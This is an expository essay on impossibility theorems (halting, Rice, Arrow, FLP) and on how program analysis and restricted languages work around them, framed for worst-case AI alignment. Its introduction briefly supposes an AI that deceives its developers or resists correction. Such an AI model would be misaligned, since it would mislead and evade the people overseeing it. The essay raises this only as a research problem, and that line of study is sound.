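# How computer science and social choice theory responded to impossibility theorems, and what follows for worst-case AI alignment

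## Three impossibility theorems and what each rules out

An impossibility theorem is a proof that no procedure of a given kind can meet a set of requirements in every case within a given domain. In computer science, no program can determine, for every program, whether it will ever stop running. Nor can any deterministic protocol guarantee that computers will reach agreement over a network with unpredictable delays if one of them might crash. In social choice theory, which studies how to combine many people's preferences into one collective ranking or decision, no voting rule that uses only rankings can satisfy all of a short list of conditions that the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1951. All three results still hold, but people use program checkers, replicated databases and elections every day.

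The theorems share a logical form: for every procedure *A*, there is some case *x* that it may have to handle on which *A* breaks a requirement. The bad case may differ from one procedure to the next, and for halting and network agreement the proof constructs it from the procedure itself. Reversing the order of "every *A*" and "some *x*" gives a much stronger claim, that there is some *x* on which every *A* breaks a requirement. None of the three theorems establishes that claim, and it is false in all three settings. The two claims are easy to confuse, and confusing them makes a limit on general methods look like a limit on every particular case.

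Some researchers in AI alignment, which aims to make AI systems pursue what their developers intend, work on a similar problem. Worst-case alignment, in Paul Christiano's sense, requires a training method for which there is no plausible story of how it could produce an AI that deceives its developers or resists correction. If every method so far has a counterexample, researchers have to decide whether to give up or change a requirement, and which one to change. Computer scientists and social choice theorists have faced that decision many times. In *Impossibility Results in AI*, Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021) collected dozens of impossibility theorems for AI safety researchers, including Arrow's, because they think knowing what is impossible helps direct effort.

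### The halting problem

The halting problem is to write a program that takes any program *p* and any input, and reports correctly and in finite time whether *p* eventually halts on that input. If such a program *H* existed, we could write a program *q* that takes the text of a program *p* and calls *H* to find out whether *p* would halt when given its own text as input. *q* then loops forever if *H* returns "halts", and halts at once if *H* returns "does not halt".

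When *q* runs on its own text, it loops forever if *H* returns "halts" for this case and stops if *H* returns "does not halt". *H* is wrong either way, so no such *H* exists.

Hamkins and Nenu (2024), in *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?*, found that neither the halting problem nor this argument appears in Alan Turing's 1936 paper, which textbooks usually credit for the argument. Turing designed his machines to run forever, printing the digits of a number. He proved that it is undecidable whether a machine prints infinitely many digits, and then that it is undecidable whether it ever prints a given symbol. Stephen Kleene gave the self-referential argument in a 1952 book, and Martin Davis introduced the name "halting problem" in 1958. Hamkins and Nenu still think a qualified credit to Turing is reasonable, since the symbol-printing problem and the halting problem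 are easy to translate into each other. Strachey (1965) published a version of the argument a few lines long in a letter to *The Computer Journal*, where he wrote that Turing had once told him a proof but he had forgotten the details.

For every candidate *H*, there is a program *q* that defeats it, but *q* contains *H*, so a different candidate gets a different *q*. The *q* that defeats *H* need not defeat other candidates. If *H* returns "does not halt" for *q*, then *q* halts, and a one-line program that always prints "halts" gets this case right. For any single program and input, either that one-line program or one that always prints "does not halt" is correct, though a programmer may not know which. Undecidability is therefore a property of the infinite collection of cases, not of any single case.

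### Rice's theorem

*Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems* (Rice, 1953) extended the undecidability of halting to nearly all other questions about a program's behaviour. Rice's theorem states that no non-trivial semantic property of programs is decidable. A semantic property is a property of what a program computes, rather than of how its text is written. For a program that accepts some inputs and not others, it is a property of the set of inputs the program accepts. A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and some lack it, and decidable if one algorithm can correctly determine, in finite time for every program, whether the program has it.

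The proof turns any decider for such a property into a decider for halting. Take the property "accepts the password *swordfish*", and suppose that *D* decides it. Someone wants to know whether a program *M* halts on an input *w*. They write a wrapper program with two steps, which does the following on any input *x*:

1. Run *M* on *w* and ignore the result.
2. If that run ever ends, accept *x* if it is the word *swordfish*, and otherwise reject it.

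If *M* halts on *w*, the wrapper reaches its second step and accepts *swordfish*. If *M* runs forever on *w*, the wrapper never finishes its first step and accepts nothing. So *D*, given the text of the wrapper, returns "yes" exactly when *M* halts on *w*, and nobody has to run the wrapper. *D* would therefore decide halting, which no program can do, so *D* cannot exist.

The argument doesn't depend on passwords. *Rice’s Theorem about Undecidability*, a University of Washington course handout, gives a general proof that uses any program with the property as the second step. The handout starts from whether *M* accepts *w* instead of whether it halts, but the steps are the same. The wrapper then behaves either like the chosen program or like a program that accepts nothing, and the argument works as long as the accept-nothing program lacks the property. If the accept-nothing program has the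 property, as with "never accepts *swordfish*", one applies the argument to the opposite property and swaps yes and no.

We can confirm that a program accepts *swordfish* by running it on the word and waiting. But no procedure, even with unlimited time, can confirm every program that never accepts the word. If one existed, we could apply it to the wrapper to confirm that *M* never halts on *w* whenever that is true. Running this procedure alongside a simulation of *M* on *w* would then solve the halting problem.

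Rice's theorem covers a program's input-output behaviour but not properties of its text, such as its length or whether a certain instruction occurs in it. It also doesn't cover bounded questions, such as whether a program accepts a word within a thousand steps, which we can answer by running the program for a thousand steps. Rice's result excludes an effective general method, but he added that "special methods for particular functions" will of course exist.

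### Arrow's theorem

Three voters rank three options. Voter 1 ranks them A, B, C, voter 2 ranks them B, C, A, and voter 3 ranks them C, A, B. If they vote on the options in pairs, A beats B with the votes of 1 and 3, B beats C with the votes of 1 and 2, and C beats A with the votes of 2 and 3. The majority preference is a cycle, so no option beats both of the others. The Marquis de Condorcet described this cycle in 1785.

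Condorcet's example shows a problem with one rule, majority voting on pairs of options. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014), earlier writers had studied particular rules and their faults, but Arrow started with properties one might want and asked which rules have them. He fixed a finite group of voters and a set of options. A profile lists each voter's ranking of the options, with ties allowed, and a rule takes a profile and returns a social preference. In their modern form, the conditions are as follows.

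- There are at least three options.
- Unrestricted domain: the rule returns a result for every possible profile. For three voters and three options that means 2,197 profiles, since each voter has 13 possible rankings once ties count.
- Transitive social ranking: the result compares every pair of options, and if society places *x* at least as high as *y*, and *y* at least as high as *z*, then it places *x* at least as high as *z*. Cycles are out.
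- Weak Pareto: if every voter strictly prefers *x* to *y*, so does society.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA): if every voter ranks *x* against *y* the same way in two profiles, society ranks *x* against *y* the same way in both.
- No dictator: there is no voter such that, in every profile, society strictly prefers *x* to *y* whenever that voter does.

Arrow's theorem is that no rule satisfies them all. With only two options, and at least two voters, majority voting does.

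IIA is the easiest condition to misread because it applies to two profiles together, not to a single election. The Borda count violates it. With three options, the Borda count gives an option two points for each first place and one for each second place. In Condorcet's profile every option gets three points, so A and C tie. Suppose the rankings change to B, A, C for voter 1, C, A, B for voter 2, and B, C, A for voter 3. Voter 1 still prefers A to C, and the other two still prefer C to A. Only B has moved, but A now has two points and C has three, so society prefers C to A.

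Other rules fail in other ways. Pairwise majority voting satisfies IIA and weak Pareto, but its ranking is not transitive at Condorcet's profile. A rule that copies voter 1's ranking makes voter 1 a dictator. A rule that always returns the same ranking violates weak Pareto at any profile where every voter prefers one option to another and the fixed ranking does not. The "case" on which a rule fails can therefore be a single profile, a pair of profiles whose rankings together violate IIA, or, for a dictatorship, a pattern across the whole domain. Condorcet's profile is not a problem for every rule. The Borda count returns a three-way tie there, which seems reasonable because each option has one first place, one second and one last. The proof relies on the unrestricted domain to supply profiles like Condorcet's.

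### The FLP theorem

Suppose several computers hold copies of a database and must either all install a transaction or all discard it. This is a case of consensus, in which each process (a program running on one of the machines) starts with a 0 or a 1, and the processes have to agree on one value by sending messages. In 1985, Fischer, Lynch and Paterson published *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process*, which proved the result now called the FLP theorem, after their initials.

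- The processes are deterministic: what a process does next depends only on its current state and on the message, if any, that it has just received.
- The network is asynchronous. Messages may take any length of time and arrive out of order, processes may run at any relative speed, and there are no synchronized clocks.
- At most one process may crash, which means that it stops for good without announcement. The others have no means of detecting this.
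- No two processes ever decide on different values, and both 0 and 1 are possible outcomes, so that a protocol which always picks 0 does not count.
- In every run, some process eventually decides.

No protocol meets all of these requirements. Every protocol that satisfies the agreement requirement and can reach either value has a run in which no process ever decides, even though at most one process crashes and every message to a working process is eventually delivered.

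The other processes can't tell whether a silent process has crashed or is only slow. If they wait for it and it has crashed, they may wait forever. If they go ahead without it, its delayed messages may have led another process to the opposite decision. This is only the intuition, and the proof has to show that no protocol avoids the problem.

Fischer and colleagues assumed a favorable environment in every respect except timing. The network delivers every message correctly and exactly once, and faulty processes stop rather than send false messages. *A Brief Tour of FLP Impossibility*, a blog post on The Paper Trail, explains that these assumptions make the theorem stronger, because a task that is impossible when little can go wrong is also impossible when more can. Their timing assumption is the least favorable possible, and the result is easier to avoid by changing it. In a synchronous network,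 where every reply arrives within a known time, processes can presume that one that doesn't reply has crashed, and consensus protocols that tolerate crashes exist.

In *Building a Theory of Distributed Systems*, a retrospective on her own work, Lynch (2025) remarks that impossibility results are much more feasible for distributed algorithms than for sequential ones, because the platforms are much less well behaved and each process has only local information. Permitting more misbehaviour in a model makes it easier to prove a task impossible, but also makes it more likely that a real system behaves better than the model assumes.

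Here too, no single case defeats every protocol. Consider two simple protocols, "everybody adopts process 1's value" and "everybody adopts process 2's value". Neither can produce disagreement, and each gets stuck only if the process it names crashes. Since at most one process crashes, no pattern of crashes and delays can stop both. But any one protocol chosen in advance can be defeated by some such pattern.

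### The possible responses

Fischer and colleagues ended their paper by remarking that such problems may well be solvable in practice, given more realistic assumptions about timing or less stringent requirements. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes two main ways to avoid Arrow's theorem in social choice, attempting less and using more information. The responses across the two fields fall into six kinds.

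- Accept one-sided error. A program checker can catch every faulty program if its users put up with false alarms, which are warnings about programs that are in fact correct.
- Restrict the inputs. Suppose that the options lie on a line, and that each voter has a favourite and likes options less the further they lie from it on either side. With an odd number of such voters, majority voting on pairs never cycles, as Duncan Black showed in 1948.
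- Enrich the information. Voters can grade the options instead of only ranking them.
- Randomize. Processes that flip coins can reach consensus on an asynchronous network with probability 1.
- Assume more about the environment. Fischer and colleagues themselves gave a protocol that always reaches a decision, provided that a strict majority of processes are alive at the start and none dies during the run.
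- Replace the goal. Processes that hold numbers can aim for values close to each other instead of identical ones.

Weakening a theorem's requirements does not always allow a rule worth using. Arrow required both strict social preference and social indifference to be transitive. In 1969 Amartya Sen showed that some rule satisfies all the other conditions if indifference need not be transitive. Allan Gibbard then showed that every such rule has a group of oligarchs. Society strictly prefers *x* to *y* whenever all of them do, and never when any of them strictly prefers *y*. If the group has one member, that member is Arrow's dictator, and if it includes everybody, a single objector can block any strict social preference.

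## Program analysis that errs on one side only

Rice's theorem rules out an algorithm that returns a correct yes or no for every program, but it allows one that returns "proved" or "don't know", as long as "proved" is always right. Such an algorithm exists, since one that always returns "don't know" qualifies. The hard part is making "don't know" rare enough that the tool is worth running.

An analysis is sound if it never certifies a program that lacks the property in question, and incomplete if it fails to certify some programs that have it. By Rice's theorem, a sound analysis that always finishes must be incomplete for any non-trivial semantic property. École Normale Supérieure's *Abstract Interpretation*, an introduction to the field, adds that it is easy to design tools that are unsound or may never finish, but much harder to design sound tools that always finish.

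An analyser checks a program one operation at a time. For each division, it either proves that the divisor can't be zero or issues a warning. A warning means only that the analyser found no proof, so somebody has to read the code to see whether it is a real error or a false alarm.

### Abstract interpretation

*Abstract interpretation* (Cousot and Cousot, 1977) gave a general theory of how to build such analysers and unified program analysis techniques that had seemed unrelated. The analyser runs a program once on a rough description of all the values its variables might take, instead of many times on particular values.

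A concrete state gives the value of every variable at some moment. Ideally, we would compute the set of concrete states that some run can reach at each line of the program, and check whether any causes an error. Computing those sets exactly would mean answering undecidable questions, so the analyser replaces each set with a description from a limited stock, called the abstract domain. The simplest useful domain describes each variable by an interval. In Miné's *Abstract Interpretation II*, the bounds may be infinite, so every set of integers fits inside some interval. When two branches of a program meet, the analyser merges [a, b] and [c, d] into [min(a, c), max(b, d)].

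Merging can add values that no run produces. If one branch sets *x* to 0 and the other sets it to 10, the merged interval is [0, 10], which includes 5. This is called over-approximation. The result of every abstract operation must include all the values that the real operation could give, and it may include others. For addition, [a, b] + [c, d] is [a + c, b + d], and for subtraction, [a, b] − [c, d] is [a − d, b − c]. If no value in the description causes an error, no real value does either.

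Loops need more care, because the analyser can't follow every pass. It looks for an interval that contains the values on entry to the loop and that another pass does not enlarge. Such an interval is a fixed point of the analysis, and by induction it covers every pass, however many there are. Consider a loop that fills an array *a* with zeros, where the array has 100 cells numbered 0 to 99:

```
i = 0;
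while (i < 100) {
    a[i] = 0;
    i = i + 1;
}
```

1. On entry *i* lies in [0, 0]. The body turns this into [1, 1], and merging the two gives [0, 1] at the start of the loop.
2. Another pass gives [0, 2], and the next [0, 3]. Going on like this would take about 100 rounds here, and for some loops it would never end. Since the upper bound keeps growing, the analyser replaces it with infinity. This jump is called widening, and the interval is now [0, +∞].
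3. The analyser checks the guess. The test *i* < 100 cuts the interval to [0, 99], the body turns that into [1, 100], and merging with [0, 0] gives [0, 100]. This lies within [0, +∞], so the guess covers every pass.
4. The analyser can now adopt the tighter interval [0, 100], and a further pass leaves it unchanged.

The program writes to the array after the test, where *i* lies in [0, 99], so the write is always within bounds. The analysis would take the same few steps if the limit were a billion.

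Widening straight to infinity sometimes loses too much precision. Suppose a loop with no exit starts with *x* = 0 and keeps setting *x* to 0.9*x* + 35. The value never exceeds 350, because 0.9 × 350 + 35 is 350. But once the analyser widens the upper bound to infinity, further passes leave it there, and the loop has no exit test that could lower it, so the analyser warns of an overflow. *A Static Analyzer for Large Safety-Critical Software* (Blanchet, Cousot and colleagues, 2003) describes an analyser that raises the bound through a list of thresholds instead. With thresholds at 10, 100 and 1,000, the interval grows to [0, 100], which is too small because another pass can take *x* to 0.9 × 100 + 35, or 125. It then grows to [0, 1000], which is large enough because another pass can take *x* no higher than 0.9 × 1,000 + 35, or 935. That bound is loose, but it rules out an overflow.

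False alarms arise when the domain can't express the fact that makes a program safe. Suppose *x* lies in [0, 10], and a program sets *y* to *x* − *x* and then divides by *y* + 1. The rule for subtraction gives *y* the range [0 − 10, 10 − 0], or [−10, 10]. The analyser therefore computes the range [−9, 11] for *y* + 1, which contains 0, and warns of a division by zero. But *y* is always 0, so the program divides by 1. The analyser recorded a range for each operand but not that both are the same variable.

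Cousot, Cousot and colleagues, in *The ASTRÉE Analyzer*, found a similar case in practice, in machine-generated code that copies X into Z and then computes X − Z. They added a domain that records expressions as well as numbers and simplifies X − Z to 0. Recording more information can remove any particular false alarm, but Rice's theorem guarantees that others will remain.

### Astrée and the Airbus code

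A group at the École Normale Supérieure in Paris began writing Astrée, an analyser for C programs, in November 2001. It checks for run-time errors, such as division by zero, arithmetic overflow and out-of-bounds array access. Nobody has to write a specification for these errors, because the rules of C already define them.

The group targeted the control software in aircraft and nuclear plants. Such a program repeats a single loop in which it reads its sensors, computes, writes its outputs and waits for the next clock tick. Much of the code comes from a tool that translates engineers' block diagrams into C. The program never requests memory while running, and its functions don't call themselves.

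Blanchet and colleagues tuned the analyser to this family by hand. They started with a program that had run for ten years without a run-time error, so they could presume that every alarm was false. They traced an alarm back to the place where the analyser had lost information, fixed that weakness, and ran the analysis again. One weakness usually caused alarms in many places, so a single fix often removed dozens or even hundreds. On their main program, which had 132,000 lines, the original analyser raised 1,200 false alarms. The refined one raised 11, and 3 on some versions of the program.

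Some of the fixes built facts about control systems into the analyser. The analyser reported possible overflows in counters of external events, because its interval for a counter grows with every pass. But the program counts each event at most once per clock tick, and an aircraft runs for a limited time. So the group added a domain that relates each variable to a hidden clock, and users supply the maximum running time.

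Digital filters were harder to analyse. In a simple filter, the program repeatedly computes a new value *aX* − *bY* + *t* from the last two values, *X* and *Y*, and an input *t*. Take *a* = 1.5, *b* = 0.7 and inputs between −1 and 1. If the analyser's only information is that *X* and *Y* lie between −M and M, the new value could be as large as 1.5M + 0.7M + 1. That is more than M for every positive M, so no such interval is stable, with or without thresholds.

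Blanchet and colleagues proved that a different shape is stable. If 0 < *b* < 1 and *a*² < 4*b*, then a pass preserves the constraint

*X*² − *aXY* + *bY*² ≤ *k*

for any *k* of at least (T / (1 − √*b*))², where T is the largest size of the input. The constraint describes an ellipse. With the numbers above, *k* can be 37.5, and it follows that a filter which starts at zero never goes beyond 14 in either direction, leaving rounding aside. The group built ellipses into the analyser as a new domain, with a correction for rounding errors. Cousot and colleagues argued that automatic refinement would have struggled here, since a procedure that learns from counterexamples would have had to invent the ellipse, along with the algorithms for handling it.

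According to the project's own page, École Normale Supérieure's *The Astrée Static Analyzer*, Astrée proved in November 2003 that the primary flight-control software of the Airbus A340 was free of run-time errors. Analyzing the program's 132,000 lines took 1 hour and 20 minutes on a 2.8 GHz PC and raised no false alarms. Cousot and colleagues reported no false alarms on three programs of 70,000, 226,000 and 400,000 lines, with running times from 46 minutes to just under 12 hours. The IEEE Control Systems Society (2019) reports that analyzing the fly-by-wire code of the larger A380 took 14 hours, again with no false alarms.

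In *Experimental Assessment of Astrée on Safety-Critical Avionics Software*, the Airbus engineers Souyris and Delmas insisted that even a small number of false alarms had to be reduced to zero. Even a tool that raises only one false alarm for every hundred risky operations will raise a thousand on a program with 100,000 such operations, according to École Normale Supérieure. Blanchet and colleagues estimated that a 5% false-alarm rate on a program of a few hundred thousand lines would require several person-years of manual proof.

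Rice's theorem implies that each analyser fails on some correct programs, but for any finite collection of programs, some abstract domain is precise enough to raise no false alarms, as Blanchet and colleagues note from earlier theory. The Astrée group managed to keep the programs on which their analyser fails outside the family they cared about. Elsewhere a programmer can often remove a false alarm by rewriting a line, but industrial rules prohibited the group from changing how the code was produced. A similar difficulty may also arise with trained neural networks.

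Astrée loses most of its precision outside that family of programs. According to *Static Analysis of Run-Time Errors in Embedded Real-Time Parallel C Programs* (2012), it accepts a large class of C programs but "cannot analyze most of them precisely and efficiently". A successor, AstréeA, was meant for avionics software in which several processes run side by side, and Airbus provided an example of 1.6 million lines. According to *INS*, a page from the French research funding agency ANR, the analyser could process the whole program after four years, but it raised many alarms. Astrée's success therefore owes as much to restricting the inputs as to accepting one-sided error.

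The proofs also depend on what users specify about the hardware, such as the range of each sensor and the longest time the system will run. If a sensor delivers a value outside its stated range, the proof no longer applies. Software with no run-time errors can also still steer the aircraft wrongly.

### Proving that loops end

Astrée doesn't prove that a program stops, and a flight-control loop is supposed to keep running. Termination provers address the halting problem itself, under the same requirement as before. A result of "terminates" must be correct, but the prover may return "unknown".

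Turing proposed the classical method in 1949. It consists of finding a ranking function, which assigns a natural number to each state of the program and decreases on every pass through the loop. A natural number can't keep decreasing forever, so the loop ends. Suppose a loop runs as long as the integers *x* and *y* are both positive, and each pass either subtracts 1 from *x* and adds 1 to *y*, or just subtracts 1 from *y*. Neither variable decreases on every pass, but 2*x* + *y* always decreases by 1.

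Software can find ranking functions like this one. Ben-Amram's *Ranking Functions for Linear-Constraint Loops* describes a method for loops whose tests and updates are linear and whose variables range over the rational numbers. The method uses Farkas' lemma to turn the search into a linear programming problem, which can be solved in polynomial time. Several researchers found versions of it independently. Bagnara, Mesnard and colleagues (2010) compared two such algorithms, based on work from 1991 and 2004, in *The Automatic Synthesis of Linear Ranking Functions* and found that they succeed under exactly the same conditions. These methods find nothing for loops that terminate but have no linear ranking function.

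This happens if we change the example so that the first kind of pass subtracts 1 from *x* and sets *y* to whatever number the user types, while the second kind still subtracts 1 from *y*. The loop always ends, but no function into the natural numbers can prove it. Whatever number *n* the function assigns to a state with *x* = 2, the user can type *n* + 1. The loop can then run for another *n* + 1 passes, so the function would have to fall below zero.

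In 2006 Byron Cook, Andreas Podelski and Andrey Rybalchenko presented Terminator, a prover that uses a set of ranking functions instead of one. For the changed example, the set is *x* and *y*. Between any state of the loop and any later state, either *x* or *y* has gone down from a positive value. This is because *x* went down if any pass in between was of the first kind, and otherwise every pass lowered *y*.

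Comparing each state only with the next one would not be enough. For example, a loop might let the user reset *y* whenever it lowers *x*, and reset *x* whenever it lowers *y*. The pair (*x*, *y*) could then alternate between (5, 5) and (4, 6) forever, even though every pass lowers one of the two numbers.

Comparing all pairs of states does suffice. If the loop ran forever, we could label each pair of moments "x" or "y", according to which variable went down between them. By Frank Ramsey's theorem, some infinite sequence of moments would have the same label for all of its pairs. That variable would keep going down along the sequence while staying positive, which is impossible for an integer.

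Terminator builds its set one ranking function at a time. It uses another program, an assertion checker, to find a path through the loop on which the current set fails. It then looks for a ranking function for that path alone, which is much easier than finding one for the whole program. If it finds one, it adds the function to the set and checks again. This procedure must give up or run forever on some terminating programs, since otherwise it would solve the halting problem. Even so, provers of this kind have worked on Windows device drivers, which connect the operating system to hardware such as printers and can freeze the machine if they fail to return.

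### Reporting only real bugs

Sound analysers suit people who are willing to do the work a proof requires. Most programmers have no use for a proof of a program that will change next week, and they soon ignore a tool that keeps raising false alarms. A tool that errs on the other side may be better for them. It reports only real bugs but misses some, so its two possible answers are "bug" and "don't know".

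Peter O'Hearn developed a theory for this choice in *Incorrectness Logic* (2020). In Tony Hoare's 1969 logic for proving programs correct, a statement consists of a starting condition, a program and a final condition. It means that every run that starts in the starting condition and ends will end in the final condition. The final condition may therefore include states that no run reaches. O'Hearn reversed the requirement, so that every state in the final condition must be one that some run reaches from the starting condition. The final condition may leave out other reachable states.

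For *y* = *x* − *x* with *x* in [0, 10], "*y* lies in [−10, 10]" is a correct final condition in Hoare's logic but not in O'Hearn's, because no run gives *y* the value −1. The false alarm about dividing by *y* + 1 therefore can't arise in O'Hearn's logic. If the program sets *y* to *x* − 5 instead, the final condition "*x* is 4 and *y* is −1" is correct in O'Hearn's logic, and the bug is real. The analyser can ignore all other values of *x* and still be right about this one. It can also skip branches or follow a loop for only a few passes. Each shortcut makes it miss some bugs but never makes it report a false one.

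In *Finding Real Bugs in Big Programs with Incorrectness Logic* (2022), Le, Raad, Villard and colleagues used an analyser based on these ideas to find 15 previously unknown bugs in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. A clean report from such a tool is much weaker evidence of safety than one from Astrée, because the analyser may not have examined the part of the program that contains a bug.

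The two kinds of error are not quite symmetrical. With unlimited time, a bug finder could expose every program that divides by zero on some input, by trying more and more inputs and running each for longer. But no sound prover, however long it runs, can confirm every program that never divides by zero, just as none can confirm every program that never accepts *swordfish*.

Many tools fall between the two. In *In Defense of Soundiness*, Livshits, Sridharan, Smaragdakis and colleagues (2015) wrote that they knew of no realistic whole-program analysis that wasn't deliberately unsound in places. The usual reason is a few language features that are hard to analyse soundly. For example, a Java program can call a method whose name it builds as a string while running. If the analyser can't work out the name, it can stay sound only by assuming that the program might call almost any method, which produces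 many more false alarms. Designers therefore often let the analyser ignore such calls and treat the rest of the language soundly.

Livshits and colleagues called such analyses "soundy" and asked designers to state which features their tools handle unsoundly. Without that statement, a user can't tell which programs the guarantee covers. Astrée avoids the problem in its own domain by rejecting programs that contain constructs it doesn't support.

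### Deciding almost every program

Hamkins and Miasnikov (2013) proved in *The halting problem is decidable on a set of asymptotic probability one* that, for a common kind of Turing machine, an algorithm can decide halting while returning "don't know" on only a tiny share of all programs. Among programs with *n* states, the share it decides correctly tends to 100% as *n* grows.

The machine reads and writes 0s and 1s on a tape that has a left end and continues forever to the right. Its program is a table with 2*n* entries, one for each combination of a state and a symbol. Each entry gives a symbol to write, a move to the left or right, and either a next state or the instruction to halt, so there are (4(*n* + 1))^(2*n*) possible tables. The head starts at the left end of the tape. If it ever moves left from there, it falls off and the computation stops, which Hamkins and Miasnikov don't count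 as halting.

If a table is picked at random and *n* is very large, the machine will almost certainly keep entering new states for a long while, because there are so many of them. Each new state has its own random entry, so the head is as likely to move left as right, and its path is a random walk. George Pólya's work on random walks, published in 1921, implies that such a walk eventually takes the head off the end of the tape with probability 1. Half of all programs do this on the first step, and for large *n* about 69% do it within five. The share that do it before repeating a state approaches 100% as *n* grows.

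The algorithm runs the program for at most *n* steps. If the machine halts or falls off the tape before it repeats a state, the algorithm reports which, and otherwise it returns "don't know". It is fast and never wrong, but it is useless because it decides only programs that never return to an earlier state. Those programs stop within *n* steps and do almost nothing, and nearly all of them crash. Any program with a working loop must repeat states, so it belongs to the vanishing fraction that the algorithm leaves undecided. Hamkins and Miasnikov make a similar point about C++. Far more texts contain syntax errors than don't, so if those with errors counted as programs that compute nothing, almost every program would be trivial.

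The result also depends on the details of the machine. A tape that is infinite in both directions has no edge to fall from, and Hamkins and Miasnikov left open whether the theorem still holds there. For all models, they could show only the much weaker result that about 13.5% of programs (1/*e*²) contain no instruction to halt, and so obviously never do. *Universality and Almost Decidability* (2015) generalized the idea by calling a set of numbers almost decidable if it becomes decidable when restricted to some decidable set of density one. But density is a fragile measure of difficulty. Hamkins and Miasnikov showed that any set of numbers can be re-encoded to have any density, without changing how hard it is to compute.

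## Restricting the programming language so that properties become decidable

Rice's theorem applies to languages in which programmers can write every computable function. In a weaker language they can't write some of the programs that make a question undecidable, so an algorithm may be able to answer the question for every program that remains. Engineers limit the control software that suits Astrée in a similar way, but only by habit, whereas the compiler for a restricted language rejects any program that breaks the language's rules.

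### From regular expressions to bounded loops

Regular expressions, which are patterns for strings of characters, are among the weakest languages in wide use. For example, `ab*` matches an *a* followed by any number of *b*s. Software can translate any classical regular expression (one without the extras that many programming languages have added) into a machine with a fixed number of states. The machine reads a string one character at a time, and its only memory is its current state. Most natural questions about such machines are decidable, including whether a machine accepts at least one string and whether two machines accept the same strings.

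In exchange, regular expressions can't count without limit. For example, no regular expression matches exactly those strings that consist of some zeros, a one, and then the same number of zeros. *Primitive Recursive Functions For A Working Programmer* (matklad, 2024) explains why. If such a string starts with more zeros than the expression's state machine has states, the machine must visit some state twice before it reaches the one. Repeating the zeros between those two visits returns the machine to the same state, so it also accepts a string whose two runs of zeros differ in length.

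Datalog, a language for querying databases, allows recursion. Its rules can define *x* as an ancestor of *y* if *x* is a parent of *y*, or if *x* is a parent of some *z* who is an ancestor of *y*. The system applies the rules until they yield no new facts. Rules can't create new names, so a database of 1,000 people allows at most a million ancestor facts, and the process has to stop. For the same reason, pure Datalog can't do arithmetic that produces numbers missing from the database. Every Datalog query halts, but Oded Shmueli proved that no algorithm can decide whether two Datalog programs give the same results on every database.

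Bounded loops allow much more. Meyer and Ritchie, in *The complexity of loop programs* (1967), studied a language that has only five instructions. They copy one variable to another, add 1 to a variable, set a variable to 0, and mark the start and end of a loop. This program doubles X:

```
LOOP X
    X = X + 1
END
```

If X starts at 5, the body runs five times and X ends at 10. The machine fixes the number of passes when it enters the loop, so changing X inside the loop can't prolong it, and every program halts. The language can still compute sums, products, powers and the *x*th prime. Meyer and Ritchie proved that it computes exactly the primitive recursive functions, a class logicians already knew, which contains nearly all the functions of ordinary arithmetic.

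Meyer and Ritchie also showed how to calculate an upper limit on a program's running time from its text. For a program with *k* instructions and loops nested *n* deep, the limit is a function *f*ₙ applied *k* times to the largest input. For positive *x*, *f*₁ doubles *x*, *f*₂ raises 2 to the power *x*, and *f*₃ gives a tower of *x* twos, each the exponent of the one below. The limit is useless by the time loops are nested seven deep. They remarked that a program that actually needs *f*₇ steps might as well contain an infinite loop, since on any input above 2 it would outlast the Milky Way.

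Some properties remain undecidable even when every program is guaranteed to halt. For any program *M* in an unrestricted language, a bounded-loop program can take a number *n*, simulate *M* for *n* steps, and return 1 if *M* has halted by then and 0 otherwise. This program always halts, and it returns 1 for some *n* exactly when *M* halts. So no algorithm can decide, for every bounded-loop program, whether it ever returns 1. Nor can any algorithm decide whether two such programs compute the same function, since one of them might be the program that always returns 0. This limit also applies to proposals to build AI systems only from parts that always halt.

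If a program is guaranteed to terminate, we can answer questions about its behavior on a single input by running it. Questions about its behavior on all inputs can remain undecidable, and so can questions about its efficiency. Meyer and Ritchie proved that once loops are nested three deep, no algorithm can always tell whether a program runs faster than its nesting suggests.

### Total functional programming

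Functional languages define functions by equations, and programmers would like to reason about those equations as they do in algebra. In *Total Functional Programming* (2004), David Turner argued that functions which may run forever prevent this. For example, if a program defines loop(*n*) as 1 + loop(*n*), computing it never ends, and subtracting loop(*n*) from both sides of the equation gives 0 = 1. Turner proposed a language in which every function is total, meaning it returns a result for every input. This excludes definitions like loop and makes ordinary algebra and proof by induction valid again.

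Agda and Rocq (formerly Coq) are languages for writing mathematical proofs as programs, and they depend on totality. A type in these languages can express a mathematical statement, and a program of that type counts as a proof of it. Without totality, a function that only calls itself could have any type, so it would count as a proof of any statement, including false ones.

The compiler can't decide in general whether a recursive function halts, so it applies a rule that it can check from the text. In an earlier version of the proposal, Turner (1995), in *Elementary Strong Functional Programming*, required each recursive call to be on a component of the function's argument. This is called structural recursion. A natural number is either 0 or *n* + 1 for some smaller *n*, and that *n* is its component. Since the data are finite, a function that always moves to a component must stop. The following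 definition of *x* to the power *n* passes:

```
pow x 0     = 1
pow x (n+1) = x * pow x n
```

An equivalent but faster definition squares *x* and halves *n*, rounding down:

```
pow x n = 1                        if n is 0
        = x * pow (x * x) (n / 2)  if n is odd
        = pow (x * x) (n / 2)      otherwise
```

For *n* = 1,000, this version needs 16 multiplications instead of 1,000. It always halts, but the compiler rejects it because *n*/2 is smaller than *n* but not a component of it. Turner converts *n* into a list of binary digits and recurses along the list, since the rest of a list is a component of it. The compiler accepts this new version, which is as fast as the rejected one.

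The rule is a sound, incomplete analysis of termination. The language excludes every program the analysis can't certify, so nobody has to decide whether a warning is a false alarm, as they do with Astrée. Abel and Altenkirch describe an implementation of such a check in *A Predicative Analysis of Structural Recursion*. Agda and Rocq use similar checks, and also let programmers justify other forms of recursion by proving that some quantity decreases with every recursive call.

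In a language where functions can take other functions as arguments, structural recursion can express functions that Meyer and Ritchie's bounded loops cannot. A 1958 result of Kurt Gödel's implies that it can then express every function on the natural numbers that first-order arithmetic can prove total. Turner estimated from experience, without a survey, that about 80% of the algorithms he ordinarily wrote already had the required form. He conjectured that, with practice, programmers could recast all the others without making them slower, though he found Euclid's algorithm for the greatest common divisor hard to express naturally.

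An operating system is supposed to run forever. To allow such programs, Turner separated data, which are finite, from codata, such as an endless stream of responses to requests. A function that produces codata may go on forever as long as each piece of output arrives after finitely many steps. This requirement also makes some programs harder to write. A program that lists all the primes has to include a bound on how far away the next prime can be, because otherwise the compiler can't verify that another one will appear.

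### What a total language cannot express

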